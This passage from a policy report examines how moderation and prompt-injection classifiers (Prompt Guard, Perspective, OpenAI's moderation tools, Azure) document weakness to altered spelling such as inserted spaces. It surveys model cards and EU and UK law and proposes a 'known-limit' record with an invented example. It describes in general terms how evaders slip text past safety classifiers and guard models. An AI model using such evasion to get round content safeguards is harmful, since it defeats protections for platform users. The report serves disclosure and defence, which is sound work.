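Meta attributes the higher recall to the new training objective. The objective penalises the model for extreme raw outputs on harmless training prompts, to discourage it from fitting them too closely. Meta reports that, as a result, prompts similar to known attacks reliably receive the highest scores, even when the harmless prompts are of an unfamiliar kind.

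None of these figures measures the effect of the tokenizer change. The card has no separate result for prompts with inserted spaces or other altered text, so the table could be the same even if the new tokenizer had no effect. To measure the effect, Meta could have trained the same model with the old and the new tokenizer and tested both versions on the same prompts with and without inserted spaces.

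The second card lists three limits: adaptive attacks, prompts specific to one application, and the smaller model's weaker performance in languages other than English. Only the first concerns evasion, and Meta describes it as the possibility that adversaries will develop sophisticated attacks to get past the classifier. A misplaced space takes no sophistication and may be a copying error, so a customer cannot tell from the card whether spacing is still a problem.

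An outside researcher later reported that version 2 still misclassified some prompts because of how its tokenizer split them. The report shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is, and version 2 may still handle altered text much better than version 1 did. The 2026 comparison of judges by Li and colleagues does not settle this, because it tested Prompt Guard 2 on changed wording, not changed spelling.

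### Old versions stay in use

In its documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to migrate and calls the new version a drop-in replacement for all uses. But version 2 lacks the injection label, which version 1 used for out-of-place instructions, such as a sentence on a web page asking a language model to recommend a certain product. Version 2 targets only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, because Meta had found the injection category too broad to be useful.

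Version 2 may therefore miss a text that version 1 flags because the text is outside version 2's task, not because of evasion. The second card also has no result for the injection set on which version 1 caught 71.4%, so a developer who relied on the injection label would need to test version 2 separately before switching.

In June 2026, the page for version 1 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, mentioned neither version 2 nor any weakness to inserted spaces. It listed 897,744 downloads in the preceding month, and the page for version 2 listed 147,935. These counts don't measure how many services use each version, because they may not cover the same month and one automated system can download a model many times. Still, many developers were probably downloading version 1 from a page that gave them no reason to replace it.

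### Comparing the two records

| | Perspective API | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Version information | No public version identifier | Separate downloads for versions 1 and 2 |
| Weakness in spelling or spacing | Named in the 2022 paper as a reason for the new model | Named on the second card as a reason for the new tokenizer, but not among the limits |
| Published result on altered text | English comments with 0 to 50% of letters altered, on a smaller model than the one launched | None on either card |
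| Testing after replacement or closure | Archived scores only, unless Jigsaw releases the models | Anyone with the files can test both versions |

Customers can't find out from either product's record how much recall the current version loses when a sender inserts spaces or replaces letters. Jigsaw published a relevant experiment but did not connect it to the model behind each customer's scores. Meta numbered its versions clearly, but it published no measurement of the repair. Customers need both a measurement and the version it applies to in order to judge the risk.

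Two products are too few to show how common such gaps are, and these two are not typical. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw published model cards, papers and tests of its own biases, which is why Perspective's failures are so well documented. A competitor with fewer known failures may have disclosed less. Both companies may also have unpublished internal test results, so a gap in the public documents does not prove that nobody ran the test.

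These histories do not prove that either repair failed. The byte-level model did better than its rivals in Jigsaw's own test, and Prompt Guard's new tokenizer may well have helped. Outsiders can test both versions of Prompt Guard on the same prompts, with and without inserted spaces, and compare how much recall each version loses. The comparison would show whether version 2 is more robust than version 1, but not how much of the difference came from the tokenizer, because Meta changed the training data and objective at the same time.

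## What classifier documentation records and what the law asks for

Customers of Perspective and Prompt Guard could not look up how much recall a given version lost on altered text. Model cards have room for that information. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page card with every trained model they release, and one of its two worked examples was a card for Perspective's toxicity classifier. Many developers now write such cards but leave out the parts about weaknesses. EU law requires platforms to publish error figures for automated moderation, but it does not require separate figures for each kind of failure.

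### Fields that could hold an evasion weakness

The proposed card has nine sections, each with several fields. The table lists the fields that could record a weakness to altered spelling. The last column gives example entries for an imaginary Polish spam filter.

| Field | What the developer should state | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version and how it differs from earlier ones | Version 3, with a new tokenizer |
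| Out-of-scope uses | Uses for which the model is unsuitable | Polish text typed without accents |
| Factors | Conditions likely to change performance, and which of them the developer tested | Added spaces (tested), look-alike letters (not tested) |
| Decision thresholds | The threshold and the reason for it | 0.7, to limit false alarms |
| Evaluation data | The test texts and any processing before the test | 500 messages, each with and without added spaces |
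| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Recall of 80% on the plain messages and 55% on the altered ones |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests needed | Combined alterations not yet tested |

Mitchell and colleagues wanted the version field to let readers "associate known bugs to the correct model versions", which Perspective's customers could not do. They also asked developers to explain why they had not tested a factor that seemed relevant. For example, skin type matters for face detection, but a developer may have no test images labelled by skin type. Under the same rule, a developer could list look-alike letters as a likely weakness before measuring their effect.

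The paper focused mainly on discrimination, so it recommended reporting results for combinations of groups, such as Black women, as well as for each group. The same reasoning applies to spelling and language. An average over all languages would have hidden how badly Röttger and colleagues' multilingual model did on added spaces in Polish.

The example card for Perspective shows how well the format can record a weakness. It compares versions 1 and 5 of the toxicity classifier on sentences that mention particular groups, so a reader can see that version 1 did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that version 5 did much better.

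But the only factor on that card is terms for groups of people. It omits misspellings, although the University of Washington researchers had reported that weakness in February 2017. The card was an illustration in a research paper, so the omission doesn't mean that Jigsaw was hiding anything. The format may not lead a developer to think of spelling. Mitchell and colleagues divide factors into groups of people, instruments and environments, and deliberately disguising a word fits none of these categories well. Most of their examples of the last two concern cameras and lighting.

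"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it. It says standards are unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term, and recommends outside audits and adversarial testing alongside model cards.

### What developers put in their cards

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues surveyed the models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a model card, and the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers found the sections of each card by keyword and sorted the contents with a topic model, a program that groups sentences by subject.

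| | All cards (%) | 100 most downloaded models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards with a training section | 74.3 | 81 |
| Cards with an evaluation section | 15.4 | 47 |
| Cards with a limitations section | 17.4 | 39 |
| Limitations sections that discuss the model's limits | 27.2 | 54.0 |
| Limitations sections that discuss the data's limits | 30.1 | 51.4 |
| Limitations sections with a disclaimer | 11.6 | 89.2 |

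About 4.7% of all cards (17.4% × 27.2%) have a limitations section that discusses what the model itself does badly. For the most downloaded models, the share is about 21%. Spelling is only one possible subject of such a discussion, and the examples Liang and colleagues give are a maximum input length and biases inherited from an earlier model. The limitations sections of the most downloaded models more often contained a disclaimer, such as a warning against using the model in production, than a description of the model's limits.

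These percentages cover models of every kind, including image generators, so the figure for text classifiers could differ. A keyword search can also miss a weakness that the developer described under another heading. The data are from 2022, before Meta released Llama Guard.

In the survey, only 2.0% of cards had a section on environmental impact, but that share was growing while the shares for limitations and evaluation were falling. Model-building software generated about 85% of the environmental sections automatically, which may help explain the growth. Software that altered the spelling of a developer's test set and entered the change in recall on the card might make sections on limitations and evaluation more common too. But it would need labelled harmful texts in the right language, which are harder to supply than an estimate of electricity use. Hugging Face's user study also found that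 limitations sections were among the hardest to write.

### Do better cards attract users?

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a detailed card makes a model more popular. They picked 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged. Subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first removes trends that affected both.

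Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise in their comparison group. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, and they call for larger studies.

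Only one of the two results was clear, so the evidence that cards attract users is weak. The experiment also cannot show how users react to an admitted weakness, because each new card added many kinds of information at once. A provider may fear that publishing recall on altered text would drive customers away, and this study neither supports nor refutes that fear.

### What five moderation services documented

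Hartmann and colleagues (2025) used the headings of the model card proposal to compare the documentation of the five commercial services they audited. The table shows the most relevant part of their comparison.

| Information in the documentation | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model date | August 2023 | No | No | March 2023 | No |
| Model version | PaLM 2 | No | No | No | No |
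| Version of the programming interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance figures | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factors that affect performance | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guidance on thresholds | Left to the customer | No | No | Advice to choose carefully | Yes |
| Caveats | No | No | No | No | Yes |

All five services gave a version for their programming interface, the set of rules a customer's software follows to send requests. That version can stay the same for years while the provider replaces the model behind it. Only Google named a model, "PaLM 2", but that is a family of language models, so the name doesn't identify which classifier produced a score.

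Perspective has an entry in every row except the two about the model's identity. But the comparison records only whether a kind of information exists, so a "yes" under caveats doesn't mean Jigsaw warned customers about misspellings. A buyer who used such a checklist would rank Perspective first and still not know how much recall it lost on altered text.

The performance figures had a similar weakness, since the AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on Jigsaw's cards came from its own test data. In the audit, Perspective reached 97.2% on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published, but 82.9% on ToxiGen, 73.9% on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 70.2% on HateXplain. These differences came from the kind of hate speech and how annotators had labelled it, and had little to do with spelling. If a published figure can be that far off for text in ordinary spelling, customers have even less reason to rely on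 it for disguised text.

Missing instructions can also cause errors. OpenAI advised customers to split long texts into pieces of fewer than 2,000 characters, but Hartmann and colleagues found no explanation of what to do when the classifier flags one piece and passes another. Suppose a customer removes the whole text if the classifier flags any piece, and each harmless piece independently has a 1% chance of being flagged. A harmless text of ten pieces then has a 9.6% chance of removal. A customer who averaged the scores instead could miss a harmful passage surrounded by harmless text.

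In its documentation, Google told customers not to depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy, and disclaimed responsibility for their use in business decisions. These warnings protect Google more than they help customers, who don't learn which texts are likely to be scored wrongly or how often that happens.

### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September 2024, after the audit ended. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the new model and is more informative than the documentation the auditors examined. It names the exact version, defines 13 categories of harm, and gives a performance figure for each.

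The figure is the AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. It ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A classifier that scores texts at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful texts in the test set. OpenAI doesn't state that share for each category, so a reader can't tell whether 0.637 reflects a weak classifier or a category with few examples. A customer also can't work out recall from the AUPRC, because the document doesn't give the thresholds at which the service flags a text.

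All these results date from the model's release. OpenAI says they do not cover more recent datasets or models, although the document is dated June 2026. OpenAI also says the model is more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages, but gives no figure for any of them.

The document does describe one weakness in some detail. The classifier may treat a sentence as hateful because it mentions a certain group. To reduce this bias, OpenAI wrote sentence templates and filled them either with a group, which made the sentence hateful, or with a random object such as a blanket, which made it safe. Adding 69,000 such examples to the training data raised the average AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. These scores measure general performance on hateful content, so they do not show how much bias remained, and they come from an earlier version of the classifier.

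The document has no comparable entry for altered spelling, although Markov and colleagues listed typing errors and adversarial inputs among the weaknesses of OpenAI's earlier moderation model. The new model may handle them better, and customers would benefit from seeing the result if OpenAI has measured this. Otherwise, the document should still include the earlier warning.

OpenAI's developer guide is much more exact about other gaps in coverage. Six of the 13 categories apply to images as well as text. For an image sent without text, the service returns 0 in the other seven, so a zero there does not mean that the image is harmless. When a language model uses software tools, the classifier checks the data the model sends to and receives from a tool, but not the tool's name or description. If a check fails to run, the customer may receive an error message instead of a score, and a program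 that ignores the error could let the text through unchecked. OpenAI could give these warnings without estimating how often each problem occurs, and developers can act on all of them.

OpenAI also warns in the guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model, so customers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them. The guide's examples use the model name "omni-moderation-latest", which can refer to a different model after an upgrade. As with Perspective, customers may then not know whether a recorded weakness still applies. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block a text.

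### OpenAI's open-weight safeguard model

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that anyone can download in two sizes. It takes a written policy and a text, reasons about the policy, and returns a label. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) lists an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test. These figures look poor because the model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. A model with 90% accuracy on each of five policies would score only 59% if its errors were independent. On a public moderation dataset from 2022, both sizes reached an F1 of 82.9%.

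The report lists two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may be more accurate, and gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing power to check everything on a platform. OpenAI has the same problem with its internal version, Safety Reasoner, and uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which texts Safety Reasoner checks. A disguised message that a small classifier scores very low may therefore never reach the larger model, a consequence the report does not discuss.

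OpenAI's documentation includes results from language and attack tests, but neither test directly measured classification. The language test used exam questions in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI states that these results do not directly assess classification. The attack test measured how often the model produced harmful answers when used as a chatbot, which OpenAI does not recommend. The Yoruba score is a reason to test the classifier carefully in that language, but it does not show how many harmful Yoruba messages the classifier would miss.

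OpenAI considers resistance to jailbreaks less important for this model because it expects companies to use it only internally. But the texts the model classifies still come from outsiders, some of whom want to mislead it. In one of the chatbot tests, a user's message tried to make the model write a phrase that its instructions forbade. The larger model resisted in 72.8% of cases, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary model it was built from. A message sent for classification could contain a similar instruction. Such an attack relies on wording, and the report includes no test with altered spelling.

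Customers write the policy themselves. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, by OpenAI and ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, explains how to write one. A sentence in the policy about disguised words could change how many of them the model catches, so a published recall figure would hold only for one version of the model with one policy.

### Microsoft's language list and spelling correction

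Microsoft says it trained and tested the Azure OpenAI filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to run their own tests in all cases. Naming the languages is more useful to a Polish customer than a claim about forty languages would be, because the customer can see that Polish is not on the list. The list does not show how much worse the filters perform in Polish, or whether the tests included misspelt text.

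Microsoft's *Text moderation concepts* explains that Azure Content Moderator, an older product, can return a copy of the text with misspellings automatically corrected, such as "lazzy" changed to "lazy". This example doesn't show how much recall the correction restores. A customer would also need to know whether the score applies to the original text or the corrected copy, and could check by submitting the corrected copy as a new request and comparing the two scores.

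Customers can also add up to five lists of forbidden terms, with at most 10,000 terms each. If the service matches terms exactly, these lists are a poor defence against misspelling. The word "refund" has 337 versions with one letter wrong, missing or added, or with two neighbouring letters swapped. At 337 entries per word, the five lists would cover about 148 six-letter words. Including versions with two wrong letters adds 9,375 entries per word, so five six-letter words would nearly fill the lists.

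Hartmann and colleagues audited Microsoft's Content Moderator in 2024. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* recommends that Content Moderator customers move to Azure AI Content Safety, on the grounds that the newer service detects harmful content more accurately and supports several languages. Customers who move have to measure the new service's weaknesses afresh, as those leaving Perspective do. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for the new service has a broader purpose than reporting test results, since Microsoft intends such notes to explain what a system can and cannot do and how the customer's choices affect it.

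### Three current documents compared

The next table compares OpenAI's two documents with the model card of Prompt Guard 2.

| | OpenAI moderation model | gpt-oss-safeguard | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion class named | None | None | Added spaces, as a reason for the new tokenizer |
| Recall on altered text | None | None | None |
| Version | Dated model name | Two named sizes | Version 2, in two sizes |
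| Languages | Forty, without separate figures | 14, tested only as a chatbot | Smaller model weaker outside English |
| Remedy for altered text | None | None | New tokenizer, with no separate measurement |

All three documents identify the model well enough for someone to link a measurement to it, but none includes that measurement. Identifying the model is still an improvement on four of the five services in the audit. Three documents, two of them from the same company, are too few to represent the whole market, but both companies have the staff and data to make the measurement.

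### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most direct rule on error figures for moderation. Article 15 requires online platforms and other intermediary services to publish a content moderation report at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must describe the tools' purposes and safeguards and include indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate. Most small companies are exempt. Article 42 requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to report every six months and to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

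Neither article requires a breakdown by evasion class. A platform that reports one error rate for Polish meets the language requirement even if its classifier misses nearly every Polish message with added spaces. Platforms need not report separate figures for languages that are not official in the EU, such as Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, so a weakness like the one Röttger and colleagues found with Arabic in Latin letters could go unreported.

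Article 15 also doesn't prescribe a formula for the error rate, so a platform can choose one that leaves out evasion. Suppose a platform's classifier removes 10,000 posts, and the platform restores 300 of them after appeals. If the platform defines the error rate as the share of removals it reversed, the rate is 3%. It would still be 3% if another 5,000 harmful posts had evaded the classifier through altered spelling, because the formula counts only removed posts. To include the missed posts, the platform would have to search for harmful text among the posts its classifier passed.

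The reporting duty applies to platforms, not to companies that only sell them classifiers. A platform may therefore have to publish an error rate for a classifier whose supplier publishes none. The platform can calculate the rate from its own decisions, but it can't easily find out why the classifier failed or whether an update changed the result.

Article 40(4) of the Act gives approved outside researchers access to data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this does not extend to moderation services such as Perspective, even though Jigsaw belongs to Google, which does have duties under the Act. They also ask whether a provider should be liable when a service it sells makes systematic errors and the customer had no proper guidance, but they do not answer the question.

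### The UK Online Safety Act

British law is less specific about error figures. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires user-to-user and search services to protect people from illegal content. If a service uses proactive technology to do this, such as software that looks for illegal content without waiting for a complaint, its terms of service must explain what kind of technology it is, when the service uses it and how it works. A general description of the classifier can satisfy this rule.

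The Act requires Ofcom, the regulator, to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias a kind of proactive technology is before recommending it in a code of practice. Ofcom can also order a service to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual abuse material, and technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy to be accredited. These rules could in principle lead to tests with disguised text, but the Act itself doesn't require a test for each evasion class. A classifier could meet a standard for average accuracy even if most of its errors were in one class.

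### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of known weaknesses, but its requirements do not apply to most moderation classifiers. Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the accuracy and robustness for which the provider has tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. Added spaces that measurably lower recall would seem to be such a circumstance. Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial examples or model evasion).

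Both articles apply to providers of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and systems that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list, so a classifier that removes insults from a comment section falls outside both articles. One that filters job applications would normally fall within them, even if it used the same tokenizer and had the same weakness to misspelling.

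The EU has also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the articles will not prescribe a set of alterations to test or require recall figures for each one. The provider of a recruitment filter will have to decide whether "gardener" with a missing letter or a space in the middle is a foreseeable circumstance that belongs in the instructions.

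## How to write a known-limit entry

A provider can record how much recall its classifier loses on altered text even where no law requires it. A known-limit entry is a dated record of one weakness in one version of a classifier. It includes the measured size of the weakness and what the provider has done about it. Many of the entry's fields come from software security practice, a taxonomy of attacks, and proposals for AI flaw reports. These sources omit some fields that matter for text, such as the tokenizer version and whether readers still understand the altered message.

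### What existing proposals and standards supply

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting faults in AI products. It adopts a broad definition of "flaw" that Longpre and others proposed in 2025: any conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A spam filter that lets "r e f u n d" through has a flaw in this sense.

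The forms the researchers compared had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name or left other details to a free-text box, but developers said they also needed the version, the user's location and how the user had accessed the model. The researchers' own form has up to 30 fields, 6 of them required. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw and statistical evidence. The researchers designed the form with advice from 49 experts but have not yet measured whether it produces more or better reports.

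*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, provides numbered categories for naming the weakness. Evasion is NISTAML.022, and evasion by someone who can only send queries to the model is NISTAML.025. According to a June 2025 notice, the report's index page contains an error, so it is safer to copy the numbers from the section headings. The taxonomy places evasion under predictive AI, not generative AI. A guard model built on a language model could belong to either, but its task is classification, so the evasion number is suitable when it misses a disguised text.

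Software developers have a similar label, *CWE-1039*, in MITRE's public list of software weaknesses. It covers failures to detect or handle inputs that someone has modified so that an automated recognition system misclassifies them. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, the same entry in a vulnerability database, adds that a classification error can become a vulnerability when security decisions depend on it. Under this label, GCVE lists a 2023 flaw in Snort, a detection engine in several Cisco products, that let outsiders bypass the policies an operator had configured. Public records of filter bypasses therefore already exist, at least for network security.

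Both labels help people search across products, but they are too broad to describe a specific weakness. NISTAML.022 covers both spaces inserted inside a word and printed glasses that fool a face recognition system. Neither label gives the size of the problem, which matters more for a classifier than for most software. A software bug is usually either present or repaired, whereas repairing a classifier may raise the share of altered messages it catches from 57% to 86%.

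### The fields of an entry

The table combines these sources with the model card proposal by Mitchell and colleagues. "New" marks this report's own synthesis, based on the tests and product histories in earlier sections.

| Field | What to record | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion class | One kind of change, in plain words | Broad label from Vassilev and colleagues or MITRE; the narrower class is new |
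| Classifier and tokenizer version | The exact model, tokenizer and any text cleaning | Model version from Mitchell and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues; the rest is new |
| Languages | Each language and script in the test | Mitchell and colleagues, as a factor that affects performance |
| Test set and size | Source and number of texts, and how the tester altered them | Mitchell and colleagues; Longpre and colleagues |
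| Threshold | The value used in the test | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Recall on clean and altered text | Counts, rates and 95% intervals for the same texts in both forms | Results by factor from Mitchell and colleagues; the matched pairs are new |
| Reader comprehension | How many of the missed texts readers understood, and who the readers were | New |
| Remedy | The repair, recall with it, and its effect on false positives | Longpre and colleagues for mitigation; Vassilev and colleagues for measuring both effects together |
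| Remaining gap | What still gets through and what nobody has tested | Mitchell and colleagues, as caveats; the measured gap is new |
| Owner | A team that can change the classifier or its text cleaning | New, prompted by a case from CERT/CC |
| Date | The day of the test | Longpre and colleagues |
| Retest trigger | Changes that make the figures out of date, and a latest date | New |

An entry should cover a class of changes rather than a single spelling. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in their prompts could flood a reporting system. Twenty entries for twenty ways of spacing out "refund" would likewise flood the list of known limits, and a customer reading them could not tell how often spacing defeats the classifier on other words. An entry for "misspellings" would be too broad, because it would average over changes that need different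 repairs.

The tokenizer needs its own version number because a developer can change how it splits text without changing the rest of the model. The entry should also state the threshold, which can change separately too. If customers choose their own thresholds, the provider should report recall at several, since recall at 0.7 may be much higher than recall at 0.9.

The owner field can be hard to fill in, even for the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes a warning CERT/CC issued about all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights. The staff did not know whom to ask for a repair. The inventors of the method could write another paper, but that would not fix any product in use, and nobody had a list of the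 products affected. For a disguised message, the owner may be the developer of the classifier or the customer who runs a text-cleaning program in front of it. If both could help, the entry should name both and state which part each controls.

A retest is due when the provider changes the model, tokenizer, text cleaning or default threshold, or adds a language. A new chat model behind the classifier also needs a new comprehension test, as explained earlier. Setting a deadline for the next retest also helps, because senders' habits can change even when the software doesn't.

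### A filled-in entry

Marigold 3.2 is an invented classifier that flags scam messages. All the figures in its entry are invented as well.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evasion class | Added spaces inside words (NISTAML.022) |
| Classifier and tokenizer version | Marigold 3.2, tokenizer version 2, no text cleaning by default |
| Language | English |
| Test set and size | 400 scam messages, each with and without added spaces, and 1,000 ordinary messages |
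| Threshold | 0.70 |
| Recall on intact text | 372 of 400, or 93.0% (95% interval 90.1% to 95.1%) |
| Recall with added spaces | 228 of 400, or 57.0% (52.1% to 61.8%); 144 messages lost, none gained |
| Reader comprehension | Adult readers of English understood 167 of the 172 altered messages that the classifier missed |
| Remedy | Optional normalization that rejoins separated letters |
| Recall with added spaces, after normalization | 344 of 400, or 86.0% (82.3% to 89.1%) |
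| False positives | 20 of 1,000 without normalization, or 2.0% (1.3% to 3.1%); 26 of 1,000 with it, or 2.6% (1.8% to 3.8%); 6 messages newly flagged, none released |
| Remaining gap | 14% of altered messages still pass; no test of spaces combined with other changes, and none by someone trying to defeat the normalization |
| Owner | Marigold detection team |
| Date | 1 September 2026 |
| Retest trigger | New model, tokenizer, normalization rule or default threshold; otherwise by 1 March 2027 |

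The intervals come from Wilson's formula, where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of messages and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the messages with added spaces, $\hat p$ is 0.57 and $n$ is 400. The numerator is 0.5748 ± 0.0488 and the denominator is 1.0096, so the interval is 52.1% to 61.8%. The simpler method of adding and subtracting $z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ gives nearly the same result here, but it is less reliable for rates close to zero, such as the false positive rate.

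More messages would narrow the interval, though slowly. The provider would need roughly 1,500 messages to get within about 2.5 points of a recall of 57%. The formula also assumes that the messages are independent, but messages built from the same template, like many of HateCheck's, are related. No interval accounts for differences between the test set and the messages a customer receives.

The drop of 36 points has its own interval, which depends on how many individual decisions changed. With 144 messages lost and none gained, the standard error is

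$$\frac{\sqrt{144 - 144^2/400}}{400} = 0.024$$

so the drop is between about 31 and 41 points. Normalization recovers 116 of the 144 lost messages, or 81%.

The changes in each direction matter even more for the false positives. The same 1,000 messages went through both versions, and six became false alarms while none stopped being one. The rise is therefore probably real, at roughly 1 to 11 extra false alarms per 1,000 messages, even though the intervals for the two rates overlap widely. If 12 messages had become false alarms and 6 had stopped being one, the net rise would also be 6, but the interval would run from about 2 fewer to 14 more. Readers couldn't distinguish these two cases from an entry that gave only the rates.

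### What the figures mean for one service

A customer needs to know what share of its harmful messages contain added spaces. If that share is $a$, overall recall without normalization is

$$0.93(1-a) + 0.57a = 0.93 - 0.36a$$

With normalization it is $0.93 - 0.07a$, provided normalization does not change recall on intact scam messages, which Marigold's provider would also have to check.

| Share of harmful messages altered | Recall without normalization | Recall with normalization | Extra scams caught per 10,000 |
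|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 29 |
| 10% | 89.4% | 92.3% | 290 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 89.5% | 1,450 |

If 1% of scams use the altered spelling, overall recall hardly changes, but if 50% do, the classifier misses a quarter of all scams. A provider that published one blended figure would have to guess this share for every customer. If it publishes separate recall figures for altered and unaltered text, customers can combine them using their own estimate of the share.

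A customer can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to turn on normalization. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 10,000 are scams. Normalization adds about 5,940 false alarms among the 990,000 ordinary messages. If 1% of the scams contain added spaces, that is about 205 extra false alarms for each extra scam caught. If half do, it is about 4. A service in the 1% case might do better to normalize only messages with long runs of single letters, and then measure false alarms again.

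These calculations treat the altered messages as a random sample of scams, but real senders are more likely to alter a message after the filter has blocked it. Of the 372 messages that Marigold would have caught in ordinary spelling, 144 (39%) got through with added spaces. This figure is more useful for a customer worried about blocked users who try again.

### What a vague warning leaves out

The sentence "The model may be vulnerable to adversarial input" would be less useful than the entry. It is true of Marigold both before and after the repair. It is also true of practically every other classifier, as CERT/CC's warning about gradient descent suggests. A customer cannot use it to choose between two products, decide whether to turn on normalization or work out how many moderators to hire.

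An auditor can also test the entry, whereas nobody can prove the vague sentence wrong. If an auditor altered 400 fresh English scam messages in the same way and Marigold 3.2 caught only 45% of them at a threshold of 0.70, that result would be 12 points below the entry's figure, a gap too large to put down to chance. The auditor's messages might be harder, the provider's test might be flawed, or the provider might have changed the model without changing its version number. All three possibilities are worth investigating, and the vague sentence would not have led anyone to them.

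A provider that has not measured a weakness can still describe it specifically. For example, "We expect added spaces to lower recall in Polish but have not tested this" gives a Polish customer something to test before launch. The entry should have an owner and a date, like any other, so that it does not stay marked "not tested" for years.

### When to publish and when to withhold

In *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, CERT/CC says that users of a vulnerable product deserve to know about its problems and how the vendor handles them. But it also warns that announcing a problem without a specific way to fix it can help attackers until a fix arrives, and it knows of no formula that always minimises harm.

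The case for publishing a known limit is strongest when deployers, the organisations that run the classifier in their own services, can act on it. A deployer that learns that added spaces defeat the classifier can turn on normalization, lower the threshold, send suspicious messages to a human reviewer or pick another product. If the provider returns only "allow" or "block" and offers no settings, the deployer can do less, though it could still clean the text before sending it. The entry helps auditors only if it includes the version, threshold and kind of alteration, which they need to repeat the test.

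Publishing an entry can also help evaders, and its figures can be used to estimate roughly how much. Suppose Marigold catches 57% of messages with added spaces and 90% of those with digits for letters, and the service suspends an account after three blocked messages. If attempts were independent, a sender who used digits would have a 27% chance of getting at least one of three messages through. A sender who had read the entry and used spaces would have an 81% chance. If the service then applied normalization, the chance with spaces would fall to 36%.

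The information helps an evader most when testing the filter is hard, the class of alteration is not already well known and the service has not fixed the weakness. If senders can try as often as they like and see at once what the filter blocked, they will soon find the weakness on their own. Spammers were breaking up words more than twenty years ago, so added spaces are already well known.

Vassilev and colleagues offer some evidence that keeping a classifier's limits secret is poor protection on its own. Recent search methods can mislead a model without any knowledge of its internals, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers also got past Proofpoint's e-mail protection by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it against the real one.

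Everyday evaders may not need such methods. In a study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 as adversarial, and the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The study concerns images rather than text, and its sample contained only pages that had raised some doubt, so it can't show what passed without raising any. Still, the finding makes it less plausible that evaders depend on a provider's documentation.

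This evidence doesn't justify publishing everything. A researcher with a script can easily send a thousand queries, but that is far too many for an ordinary user with one account. Vassilev and colleagues defend imperfect testing before release because it can make an attack take more effort than many attackers will spend. Withholding ready-to-send messages also raises the effort required, since copying one takes almost none.

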